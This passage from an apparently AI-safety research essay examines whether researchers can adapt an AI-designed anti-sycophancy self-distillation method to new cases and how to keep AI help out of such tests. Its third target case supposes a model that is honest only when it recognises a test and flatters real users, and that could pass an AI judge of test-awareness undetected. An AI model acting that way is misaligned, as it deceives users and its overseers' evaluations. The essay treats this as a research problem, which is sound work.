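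Almost all of the loss comes from Venus, because reverse KL mainly penalises the student for favouring words that are unlikely under the teacher. Forward KL, which swaps the roles of S and T, would be 0.83 here, mostly because the student gives too little probability to Mercury. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the key difference is that reverse KL uses samples from the model in training, while forward KL uses samples from the target. So a participant who replaces the student's answers in step 3 with the teacher's also changes what the loss measures.

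The loss is less informative after a mistake. If the student has already written "Venus", the teacher has to continue from the clean question followed by "Venus". It may well give "is the closest planet" a high probability, as the student does, and D will then be small for those words. Most of the correction therefore has to come at the word that gives the answer.

### What the recipe assumes

The recipe depends on at least five assumptions:

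- Someone can remove the pressure without changing the task or the right answer.
- The model answers well when the pressure is gone.
- The model gives in to the pressure during training, since otherwise D is close to zero and there is nothing to learn.
- The student and the teacher both have a probability for every possible next token, given the answer so far.
- The anchor pairs cover the abilities that need protecting.

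The second assumption seems reasonable for simple facts and at least one small model. Chen and colleagues print a human researcher's mini-paper that cites an experiment on Gemma-2-2B. Copying internal signals from a clean prompt into a pressured one raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. The model apparently had the right answer available, but the pressure kept it from using that answer.

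It is less reasonable for questions the model finds hard. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL gives an unstable signal when the teacher spreads its probability over many words. The human researcher's mini-paper includes a sensible precaution, which is to ask each question several times without pressure and keep only the questions where nearly all the answers match a reference answer.

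*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for this kind of training to succeed: the student and teacher should think in compatible ways, and the teacher must have something new to offer. A frozen copy of the student easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends entirely on the difference between the two prompts. Each target case below interferes with that difference or with how the loss measures it.

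### An agent that finds the pressure in a document

In the first target case, an agent has to find out why an online shop's payment page keeps crashing. It can read files and run commands. One file is a memo from the lead engineer, who lists the three crash dates and says she is certain the database caused them. But the server logs show that a security certificate had expired. The agent tends to believe the memo and spends its time on the database.

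It isn't clear what the clean prompt should be here. If the participant deletes the memo, the teacher loses the dates it needs to find the right logs. The engineer's opinion is also evidence, since lead engineers are often right about their own systems. In the planet example, the user's belief wasn't useful evidence because the model could already answer correctly without it.

A participant who only copies the procedure might remove every document that contains an opinion from the teacher's prompt, let the student complete the whole task, and train on all of it. The loss would probably fall, but the student would be learning to behave as if the documents did not exist. The agent that designed the winning deception method for Chen and colleagues similarly warned in its mini-paper that training a model to ignore misleading text added to a prompt may teach it to ignore all added text, including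 harmless formatting requests.

Someone who understands the recipe would see that the two prompts should differ only in the pressure. She could cut the verdict from the memo but keep the dates. She could also add tasks in which the engineer is right. With the neutral memo, the teacher has to check the logs in both kinds of task, so the student should learn to check them rather than simply disagree with engineers.

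She also has to deal with what the student does after reading the memo. By its twentieth step, the student may have run six database checks and written "the lead engineer has identified the database" in its notes. Those notes are part of h, so the teacher also reads them and is exposed to the pressure even though its own memo contains none. Fu, Huang and colleagues argue more generally that the training signal has to remain informative on text the student has produced. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of research on such failures, calls the token-by-token version of the loss surprisingly brittle in long tasks.

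One solution is to train only on the first few decisions after the agent reads the memo. This also helps because the loss is averaged over every token in the answer. If an answer has 5,000 tokens and the student's choice to examine the database is a single token with a D of 1.23, that choice adds only about 0.0002 to the average loss, and the thousands of tokens in which the agent is just typing commands could outweigh it.

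Another solution drops the clean prompt. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method whose teacher sees feedback from the environment, such as error messages. In the payment example, the teacher could see the log line about the certificate before the student finds it. A participant who proposes this has understood that the teacher needs some advantage over the student, and that the absence of pressure was only one way to provide it. She would still have to make sure the student learns to look for the log line, since it won't be given the line in real use. If she trained on the final diagnosis alone, the student might just learn to blame certificates without checking the log.

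### A diffusion language model

The second target case keeps the planet questions but changes the architecture. Most language models write from left to right and give a probability for each next token. A masked diffusion language model starts with every token of the answer hidden and fills them in over several rounds, not necessarily in order. Its prediction for a hidden token depends on which other tokens are visible at that moment, so there is no single "answer so far" for h to stand for.

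Multiplying the predictions together also doesn't give the probability of the whole answer. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains that these models cannot calculate that probability exactly and use an approximation called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To estimate it, a program hides a random share of the tokens in an answer, scores how well the model predicts them, and averages the scores over many maskings. The estimate is noisy with only a few maskings.

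Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, show what people did when they faced this problem with a different method. They adapted DPO, the loss in the agent's mini-paper on sycophancy, to an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model called LLaDA. DPO compares a preferred answer w with a rejected answer l. Leaving out the prompt, its loss is:

loss = −ln σ( β [ln S(w) − ln R(w)] − β [ln S(l) − ln R(l)] )

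S is the probability from the model being trained, and R is the probability from a frozen reference model. β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour w over l more than the reference model does.

Zhu and colleagues kept this comparison and replaced each of the four logarithms with an ELBO estimate. That created a new problem, because noise in the four estimates makes the loss both erratic and, since σ is not a straight line, wrong on average. They proved that both errors shrink if the part inside the outer brackets becomes less noisy, and they reduced its noise in three ways:

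- They used more maskings for each estimate, eight by default.
- They gave each masking its own randomly chosen share of hidden tokens, instead of trying several maskings with the same share.
- They used the same maskings for the model and the reference model.

The last change requires no extra computation and has the largest effect. Suppose the two models are still identical, so the true difference between them is zero. With separate random maskings, the estimates for one answer might be −42 and −37, a false difference of 5. With the same maskings, the two estimates are equal, so the difference is zero. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with four maskings, the variance of the comparison was 2.2 when the models shared maskings and 2,183.7 when they did not.

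Benchmark scores hardly showed this. Without shared maskings, accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%, and the score on one test of answer quality rose from 13.9 to 15.6. A participant in the modification test could therefore miss the noise problem completely and lose very little on a benchmark. The finished model improved on the original LLaDA, for example from 78.6% to 83.3% on the maths problems, but none of the reported benchmarks measures sycophancy.

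If organisers used the mini-paper's DPO method as the source method and LLaDA as the target, participants could find most of the solution in this paper. The self-distillation recipe leaves more to do. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their techniques would also work for a KL term, which they write roughly as the average of:

B_S(y) − B_R(y)

B is the ELBO estimate for a whole answer y that the model in training wrote. They did not test this, and it assumes both models see the same prompt.

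A participant who only copies the recipe might force the diffusion model to behave like an ordinary one by hiding everything after a given position, taking the model's prediction for the next token and calculating D as before. The code would run, and sycophancy might fall somewhat, since the model can predict from left to right. But she would be correcting the model in an order in which it doesn't normally write, and she would need a separate calculation at every position.

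She might instead copy the KL formula, putting the pressured prompt in the student's term and the clean prompt in the teacher's, and adjust the student to lower the average over its sampled answers. This looks right but would teach the student almost nothing. The teacher's term doesn't depend on the student's settings, so it doesn't affect the adjustment. The student's term pushes down the probability of every sampled answer, whether it says Mercury or Venus, and these pushes cancel out on average because the student samples its likelier answers more often. To fix this, she has to weight each push by how much more likely the answer is for the student than for the teacher. The original recipe avoids the problem because D sums over all possible next words, weighting each by the student's own probability.

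A participant who understands the loss well might avoid using whole-answer probabilities. She could let the student answer under pressure, hide some tokens of that answer, and have both models predict them, the student with the pressured prompt and the teacher with the clean one. She would calculate D for each hidden token and repeat this with many random maskings. The result differs from the reverse KL between whole answers, but it also reaches zero when the student's predictions under pressure match the teacher's without it. She would need to test this method, especially to find out how many tokens to hide.

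Whichever version she chooses, she can easily check her code with the anchor pairs. Before training, the student and teacher are identical and see the same prompt, so with shared maskings the loss on every anchor should be zero, apart from rounding errors. If it isn't, she has probably made a mistake. The check doesn't work for the pressured pairs, where the prompts differ and the errors cancel less well. The errors may cancel worst in the pairs that matter most, where pressure changes the answer completely.

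### A model that behaves well only when it is tested

In the third target case, the model and the training code stay the same. Users ask the model to assess their business plans, and the pressured prompt adds "I've left my job to do this." The organisers tell participants to assume that the model gives honest assessments only when it recognises a test. When it takes the user for a real person, it praises every plan:

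| What the model takes the situation for | Clean prompt | Pressured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A test | Honest assessment | Honest assessment |
| Real use | Praise | Praise |

The recipe compares the two columns, and in this model they are the same. If the model recognises both prompts as tests, the student and the teacher are both honest. If it takes both for real use, they both praise the plan. In either case the loss is close to zero and training changes nothing. Training could also make the model worse if the pressured prompts come from an obvious template and look like a test, while the clean ones look real. The student is then honest, the teacher flatters, and the student learns to flatter.

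No published experiment seems to have tested this recipe in such a case, but *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested two similar methods on models deliberately made sycophantic. One trains the model to give its clean answer to the pressured prompt, and the other trains it to have similar internal signals for both prompts. On average, sycophancy rose by 10.0 percentage points with the first and 18.8 points with the second. The first increase could be chance, since sycophancy fell in 35% of the 20 runs, but the second was consistent. Africa and Mani explain that these models' clean answers were often sycophantic already, so training reinforced the sycophancy. The same kind of training helped when Irpan and colleagues used it on models whose clean answers were usually fine.

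Africa and Mani's result supports the claim that a model is a bad teacher if it has the fault even without pressure, but they did not test models that hide their behaviour from testers.

A participant who copies the procedure would write new clean and pressured prompts about business plans, train the model and report that it passes the benchmark, though it would have passed before training too. Chen and colleagues recognise this danger in their experiments with larger models, where they reject any training that makes the model show more signs of knowing it is being tested. An AI judge rates those signs from 1 to 10, based on the conversation. This check is useful, but a model that recognises a test without showing it would get the best possible rating.

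Whether the recipe can be adapted depends on what else the organisers say about the model. Suppose they add that it recognises tests by one known cue, such as the absence of a customer's name. The participant can then compare the rows of the table instead of the columns. She gives the teacher a prompt without a name, which brings out the honest assessment, and gives the student the same prompt with a name, which brings out the praise. Their answers now differ, so the loss is large and the student learns to give real customers the assessment it would have given in a test. This adaptation changes only how the pairs are written, but it would be hard to find without understanding why the original pairs worked.

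If the organisers now say that nobody knows the cue, and that the model may recognise any prompt the developer can write as a test, the right answer is that this method cannot be adapted. The student learns only from differences between its behaviour and the teacher's. To create those differences, the developer needs prompts that bring out the bad behaviour during training, and by assumption nobody can write such prompts on purpose. Better data, more anchors or a different divergence would not help. The developer needs another source of information, such as a way to tell from the model's internal signals whether it takes a situation for a test.

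Participants should be free to give this answer, but "the model is deceptive, so self-distillation won't work" is not enough, because it would be wrong in the version with the known cue. To answer well, they need to name the assumption that fails, show what happens to the loss, and say what new information would make the method usable again. They could also support their answer with a small experiment on a model that the organisers have trained to behave well only when a secret cue is present. If they run the recipe without knowing the cue, the loss should stay close to zero while the flattery continues.

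Organisers could give some participants the version with the known cue and others the version without it, and not tell either group that two versions exist. Otherwise, when participants who expect a trick get stuck, they may say the method cannot be adapted.

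## Keeping AI help out of the test

An AI agent wrote the sycophancy recipe, and another agent could probably adapt it to at least some of the target cases. A participant who gave the work to an agent might submit a good adaptation while understanding very little of it. The unaided condition prevents this, but it also removes tools that many researchers use every day, and some participants may fail only because they lack them. Organisers therefore have to decide what kinds of help to exclude, and when.

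### Why exclude AI

The main reason to keep AI help out of the test is that the result may otherwise measure the AI's ability instead of the person's understanding. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Half of them used an AI agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only general syntax examples, so they had to write the code or adapt the examples themselves. In the chatbot group, students who had done well on an earlier web programming quiz also built better games. In the agent group, nearly everyone's game scored highly and quiz results didn't predict how good a game was, so the games alone couldn't show which students were stronger programmers.

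*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI system for help did worse once it was no longer available, and a forecast based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone.

The second reason to exclude AI help is independence, which Heidari and Mohseni ask for when people check an AI system's results. A participant who asks an AI assistant why the source method works may be asking the model that designed it, and may then make the same mistake as the model.

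People may also have to work without AI. Balepur and colleagues mention outages and confidential projects. In alignment work, a developer that suspects its best model of misbehaving may also not want that model to repair the method that constrains it. This reason is weaker than the other two, because the developer could often use an older model or another company's.

### The case against the ban

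Researchers normally work with AI, so a test without it may measure skills they no longer need, as a long-division exam might for accountants. Bransford and Schwartz similarly criticize testing people without their usual resources.

Even psychologists who worry about lost skills accept part of this objection, as do some computer scientists. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers on a new library but left code-writing questions out of their quiz, because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI query or a web search. They kept questions about debugging, reading code and concepts, which they thought mattered more for people who supervise AI-written code.

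The objection is therefore strong against banning AI help with coding, but much weaker against banning AI help with design. Design involves deciding which parts of a method can change and which parts the method depends on. A developer willing to leave that decision to AI systems has little use for the modification test.

### What to ban at each stage

"No AI" is too vague a rule for a test that lasts several days. Participants study a method, design a change, write code and run experiments, and a ban affects each stage differently.

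| Stage | What a ban adds | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the method | Participants form their own view of why it works | People who would normally ask for explanations learn more slowly |
| Designing the adaptation | The central idea comes from the participant | Researchers lose a partner for trying out ideas |
| Writing code | No design decision can slip in with the code | Syntax and typing speed affect the result |
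| Running experiments | The participant decides what to try next and what a result means | Participants spend time watching for crashes and complete fewer runs |

The ban on AI help with design has to be absolute, because the test measures design. For experiments, organisers can separate routine work from judgement. An ordinary script can start a run, restart it after a crash and collect the scores, but an AI agent that reads the scores and suggests the next run is doing the participant's thinking.

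Some AI has to stay in the test. Petri, the tool from Chen and colleagues' study, uses AI models to provoke bad behaviour and to rate it, and many benchmarks also rely on AI judges. Participants can use these tools to measure their results if they see only the numbers, because a judge's written comments might explain what went wrong.

The model that participants are training may itself be able to answer questions about machine learning. A small one won't be much help, but an 8-billion-parameter model could at least remind someone how to write a loss function. Organisers can require participants to use the model only through the experiment's own program, which records every prompt.

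### How AI help changes what people learn

The study period is the hardest stage to decide about, because experiments disagree on whether people learn better or worse with AI.

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but chance could explain that difference.

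The gap was widest on debugging questions. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that people learned from fixing the errors themselves.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged below 40%. Those who asked for explanations as well as code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more. Each of these groups had only two to seven members. People also chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who scored higher may just have been more eager to learn.

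A newer experiment is consistent with the main result. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on programming tasks, and 26 without it scored 69%. But the AI group did worse on a quiz about the material, scoring 41% to the other group's 53% immediately afterwards and 39% to 52% two days later.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without it than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference is less certain. Cheating may explain part of the first result, because the AI group broke the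 rules of the first test more often. Excluding the rule-breakers reduced the gain from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how they were identified. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so Shen and Tamkin's result is not typical of the wider research.

The two sides may not contradict each other, because AI seems to hurt learning when people have it do the work and may help when they have it explain. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and only 9% mostly had it do the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 pupils, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%.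 *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that a version of the AI tutor with built-in guidance largely removed the harm. Nobody has tested this explanation on researchers who spend several days studying an alignment method.

A developer only needs to know whether its researchers understand the method, so it may not matter if an AI system taught them. The better reason to ban AI help during the study period is that a fluent but false explanation could mislead every participant in the same way. The fixed sheet of questions and answers suggested earlier is a reasonable compromise, since the organisers can check the AI system's answers before anyone reads them. They should still ban agents that edit or run code during this period, because participants get to know a method by reproducing it, and an agent could do that for them.

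Balepur and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the modification test. After building their games, the students had to answer questions about their own code and then extend it, for instance by adding a new way to win, all without the agent. The students who had used the agent earlier did much worse on the questions but slightly better on the extension. They had started from better code, and when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the agent group did worse on the extension too. The adjustment is questionable because the agent itself had affected the quality of the starting code. Still, the unadjusted result suggests that people can extend good code without understanding it well. The modification test partly avoids this problem because every participant starts from the same source method.

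### Letting AI write code to an exact specification

In a strict version of the test, participants write all the code themselves. In a looser one, they specify exactly what the program should do, and an AI system turns that into code. The AI may not suggest changes, fill gaps or comment on whether the idea is good.

The looser version is closer to how researchers work and depends less on their memory for syntax, but no specification covers everything. For the diffusion model in the sycophancy example, a participant might write, "Hide a random half of the student's answer, have both models predict the hidden tokens, and calculate the loss." She hasn't said whether to hide the same tokens from both models. A good AI programmer would probably do so without mentioning it, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with a related method, that choice removed nearly all the noise. The AI would have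 made one of the most important decisions in the adaptation, possibly without the participant realizing that a decision was needed.

An AI that asks about every gap in a specification would still be helping the participant, because a question like "Should both models have the same tokens hidden?" is a large hint. Organisers could instead keep each specification together with the AI's code, have a specialist mark every decision that appears only in the code, and ask the participant about those decisions afterwards. If she immediately says that the hidden tokens must match and explains why, she probably left that out because it was obvious to her. If the question puzzles her, the organisers should credit the decision to the AI.

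Balepur and colleagues' chatbot is a compromise between allowing AI help and banning it. It had no access to the students' code, was instructed to refuse anything beyond help with syntax, and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time. A researcher could ask it how to select random positions in a list without showing it what they were for. Participants may dislike these limits (one student called the chatbot "totally useless"), but they give the AI much less opportunity to contribute an idea.

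The right version depends on the purpose of the test. If the developer wants to know whether people could repair the method during an outage, or when they distrust every available model, those people should write the code themselves. If the developer wants to know whether people understand the method, the syntax chatbot is probably the best choice. Exact specifications make more sense for a complicated method, where writing the code by hand would take up most of the test.

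### Separating rusty coding from poor understanding

A researcher may know exactly how to adapt a method and still fail the test because she has not written a training program without AI help for two years. Her failure looks the same as that of someone who never understood the method.

Shen and Tamkin ran into this problem in a pilot with 20 programmers. Within the time limit, 90% of those with AI finished both tasks, compared with 60% of those without. Screen recordings showed several people without AI struggling with ordinary Python unrelated to the library they were learning, such as formatting text or handling an error. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment.

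Those programmers may have forgotten the syntax, or they may never have memorized it. There is little direct evidence that experienced programmers lose skills by using AI. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of the practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a challenge, but the paper notes that such answers do not establish a measurable change in ability. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding skills deteriorate when people stop practising them, but the controlled study it cites measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost existing skills. *Echoes of AI* (2025) nevertheless suggests that companies may need "keepskilling" to maintain their developers' core abilities.

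Organisers can measure each participant's unaided coding skill with a baseline task before the study period begins, so they don't have to settle whether using AI causes that skill to decline. For example, they could give each participant half a day to work on an ordinary model-training program unrelated to the source method. The participant would add a second source of data, replace the loss with one the organisers provide as a formula, and find a planted bug. The instructions would specify what to do at every step, so the task would require coding skill but no new ideas.

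If she finishes the baseline task in two hours and later fails to adapt the source method, poor coding is an unlikely explanation. If she is still struggling with the data files when the half-day ends, a failure on the target case will be weak evidence about her understanding. In that case, she could practise without AI for a few days and then try a second baseline task. A quick improvement would suggest that she was only out of practice. If she doesn't improve quickly, she could take the version with exact specifications.

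The baseline should use the same programming libraries and the same kind of computer as the target case, and it should not be too easy. Shen and Tamkin's warm-up, drawing a border around some text, takes users of their platform four minutes on average. Adjusting for how long people spent on it barely changed the main result. Balepur and colleagues used a 12-question quiz on web programming, which is quicker to score but doesn't show whether someone can get a program to run.

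Organisers could also set two baseline tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, and have half the participants start with each. Comparing each person's results on the two tasks would show how much they normally rely on AI. It might also show that some researchers are only a little slower without it, which would weaken the objection that the test measures obsolete skills.

Banning AI suddenly may itself make people perform worse or give up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant and then removed it without warning. These people solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%. The rules for excluding participants had probably left more weak students in the AI group.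 In a larger experiment with better rules, the gap was smaller, 71% against 77%, and there was no clear difference in skipping. Alignment research is also very different from doing arithmetic for a few dollars, and a specialist is less likely to give up after a few minutes. But it is easy to tell participants weeks ahead which tools they will lose, and to record whether someone who failed ran out of time or gave up.

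### Finding people who will work without AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that it has become hard to recruit for this kind of work. In an experiment with data from early 2025, it randomly assigned experienced programmers to do each of their tasks with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

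By then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Another compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

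This made the measurement unreliable. Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were likely those AI helped most. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The modification test avoids one of these problems because the organisers choose the task, so participants can't withhold it. METR's ideas for future experiments include fixed tasks, shorter and more intense sessions, and higher pay. Shen and Tamkin had no trouble recruiting participants when they paid $150 for a session of about an hour, but nine days without AI is much more to ask.

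People can still refuse to take part, and those who agree may be the ones who rely on AI least. If a developer invites 20 of its researchers and the six who accept all write their own code for pleasure, their results will overstate how well the other 14 would do. Organisers should report how many people declined and why. They could also ask everyone they invite to do the half-day baseline, which more people may accept, and then compare those who went on to the full test with those who did not.

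### Enforcing the rules

Asking people not to use AI is not enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the second pilot only lowered this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens and confirm that nobody in the no-AI group used it. Balepur and colleagues gave students a syntax chatbot partly because they expected a complete ban to fail.

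Those participants were mostly strangers working online for a fee or course credit. Professional researchers have a reputation to protect, but they may also have more to gain, especially if their employer needs them to pass before it can use the method. Someone outside the company should therefore supervise the test.

In-person supervision helps but isn't perfect. Contractor and Reyes used seating charts, desk dividers and two supervisors per room, and some students still broke the rules during the first test. University exam results also suggest that supervision matters. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) reports a comparison of 648 students on two online courses, where average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower under webcam supervision than in earlier, unsupervised years.

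Participants in the modification test should work in a supervised room on computers without internet access. The organisers can load the papers, manuals and code libraries participants are likely to need, and a librarian or assistant can fetch others on request. This is slower than using the web, but search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results, and many code editors complete lines with AI by default. The computers still need a connection to the machines that run the training. That connection should accept only training jobs and return only scores and error messages.

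Supervising the room is not enough when a test lasts several days, because participants go home in the evening. Someone could describe the target case to a chatbot and come back with a solution. Organisers can reduce the temptation by revealing the target case in the morning and collecting a written design before anyone leaves. They should also save each version of the code and the time of each run, so they can see if a participant leaves on Tuesday with a confused plan and returns on Wednesday with a complete and unusual one. This would be a reason to question her but not proof of cheating, since she may have thought of it herself overnight.

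Oral questions are the best way to follow up. An examiner can spend half an hour asking why the participant changed one part and kept another, what she expected from a run that failed, and what would happen with a different setting. Since she could have memorised good answers, the examiner should also have her make a small change on the spot. In the sycophancy example, he might say that the frozen teacher is no longer available during training and ask what she would do.

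A participant who broke the rules by getting the idea from an AI system overnight, and then worked to understand it, may answer all of these questions well. She does understand the adaptation by then, but nobody can tell from her answers whether she would have found it alone. Only the supervised room, the offline computers and the early written design help establish that.

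## Setting up comparison groups and scoring the adaptations

Suppose six out of ten supervised researchers adapt an AI-designed method to its target case. They may have understood the method, or most specialists may be able to solve that case without seeing the method. Organisers can find out which explanation is right only if comparable researchers attempt the case under different conditions. The organisers also need to know beforehand that the case has a solution, and to decide what counts as solving it.

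### Developers who inherit AI-assisted code

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for alignment methods. The closest experiment is about ordinary software. In *Echoes of AI* (*Empirical Software Engineering*, 2026), Markus Borg and colleagues tested whether code that one developer writes with AI help is harder for the next developer to change.

The experiment had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 versions with AI assistants, such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor, and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. Forty of them built on AI-assisted code and 35 on unassisted code.

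Random assignment matters here because first-phase participants had mostly worked in the way they preferred, and those who used AI included more Java beginners. In the second phase, participants were randomly assigned the code they inherited.

| Second-phase result | Built on AI-assisted code | Built on unassisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth, an automatic score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to follow | 8.49 | 8.44 |
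| Median share of the code's lines that its tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Average answer to ten questions about how productive the developer felt (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The gap in finishing time was 37 minutes, with an uncertainty range from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase. With 75, they had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one, so the result is mainly evidence against a large effect.

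The times also varied for reasons unrelated to the code. About half the participants did not finish in one sitting, and many of them estimated their working time afterwards. The instructions deliberately let participants decide how much to tidy up. One developer spent 13 hours on the second task, while another said the actual changes took under five minutes.

Two further limits matter more for the modification test. First, Borg and colleagues analysed only solutions that worked. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, 150 never submitted a working solution, many perhaps because they never started. Organisers of a modification test cannot leave such people out, because failure to adapt the method is one of the results they want to measure. Second, the experiment ended in January 2025, before coding agents became common. Its AI-assisted developers mostly used tools that complete code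 or answer questions, and they still steered the work themselves.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, studied code written by AI agents, but they used agents rather than people to modify it. They deleted the bodies of some functions in real software projects and had an agent rewrite them. The agent's version and the human original both passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to make the same change to each version, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

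They did this with four AI models and four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent completed fewer tasks when it started from agent-written code. The largest drop was from 45.2% to 32.0%. In the other four, it did equally well or better. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, calls the effect consistent, which slightly overstates it.

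Small changes in how the code handled bad input predicted which version would cause trouble better than standard measures of code complexity, which mostly failed to do so. For example, an agent's version might silently use a default value where the original would report an error. Similarly, if a training script silently skips examples with a missing label, nobody may notice until a participant moves it to a dataset where thousands of labels are missing.

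The modification test needs people without AI to extend something an agent designed, and neither experiment covers that combination. Patel and colleagues considered having people do the later work but left it out because it would have required recruiting many developers.

### Four groups of participants

Organisers can learn different things from four groups, all of which attempt the same kind of target case without AI.

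| Group | What participants receive | What a comparison with the full-material group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full material | The AI-designed method's code and its written explanation | |
| Code only | The code without the explanation | Whether the explanation helps |
| Problem only | The target case, but no source method | Whether knowing the method helps |
| Human-designed method | The code and explanation of a method that people designed | Whether the AI-designed method is harder to adapt |

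The problem-only group is the most important comparison. In the sycophancy example, its members would receive the diffusion language model, the planet questions and a benchmark, and could reduce sycophancy in any way they liked. If 60% of the full-material group and 55% of the problem-only group succeed, studying the method made little difference, so organisers have no good reason to credit the successes to understanding it.

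This comparison is fair only if both groups have had equal practice with the training code and the benchmark. People who spend two days on the source method get that practice as they work, so the problem-only group should spend two days on a standard method for the original model, such as ordinary preference optimisation. Otherwise the full-material group may do better just because its members are more familiar with the code and data files.

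If the code-only group does as well as the full-material group, the developer can stop writing explanations or try to improve them. If it does better, the explanation may have misled people. This comparison is useful, but organisers who cannot run every group should drop the code-only group first.

The human-designed method is the hardest to choose. Without it, a low pass rate might only show that people find it hard to adapt anyone's method. The two methods have to be similarly difficult, and it is better to match them on things that organisers can measure separately, such as the length of the code, the number of parts, how well each method works in its original setting, and how many lines must change to make it work in the target case. Asking specialists to pick two methods that are equally hard to understand would defeat the purpose, because if AI-designed methods really are harder to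 understand, that choice would hide the difference.

The ideas that Chen and colleagues collected from human researchers are one source of such methods, but only four of the seven failures had a human idea that improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability.

An organiser also needs several pairs of methods, preferably from more than one agent, to draw conclusions about AI-designed methods in general. With one pair, she can conclude at most that this AI-designed method was harder to adapt than this human-designed one. The second phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment used 51 different versions of the recipe application, so one badly written version could not decide the result. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of agent-written code in real projects, several measures of quality and maintenance differ more between agents than between agents and people.

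Organisers should assign participants to groups at random. With few participants, random assignment can still put most of the good programmers in one group, so organisers can first rank everyone by their performance on the unaided coding task described earlier, then take people four at a time from the top of the list and randomly assign one to each group.

### Checking that someone can solve the target case

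Organisers have to check that a method can be made to work in the target case before they test people on adapting it. If nobody could have made it work, a failure is little evidence about a person's understanding. Anthropic's April 2026 weak-to-strong study shows that even a very successful method may not transfer to a new case.

Wen and colleagues, whose agents trained a strong model with a weaker one's labels, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

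gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

The best possible result is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the best possible result is 80%, and a new method reaches 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the 20-point gap.

The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The human researchers tuned existing methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents' best method recovered 0.97, after the agents had worked for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

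Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding. They allowed themselves to change the methods' settings but not to add or remove parts. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It depended on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

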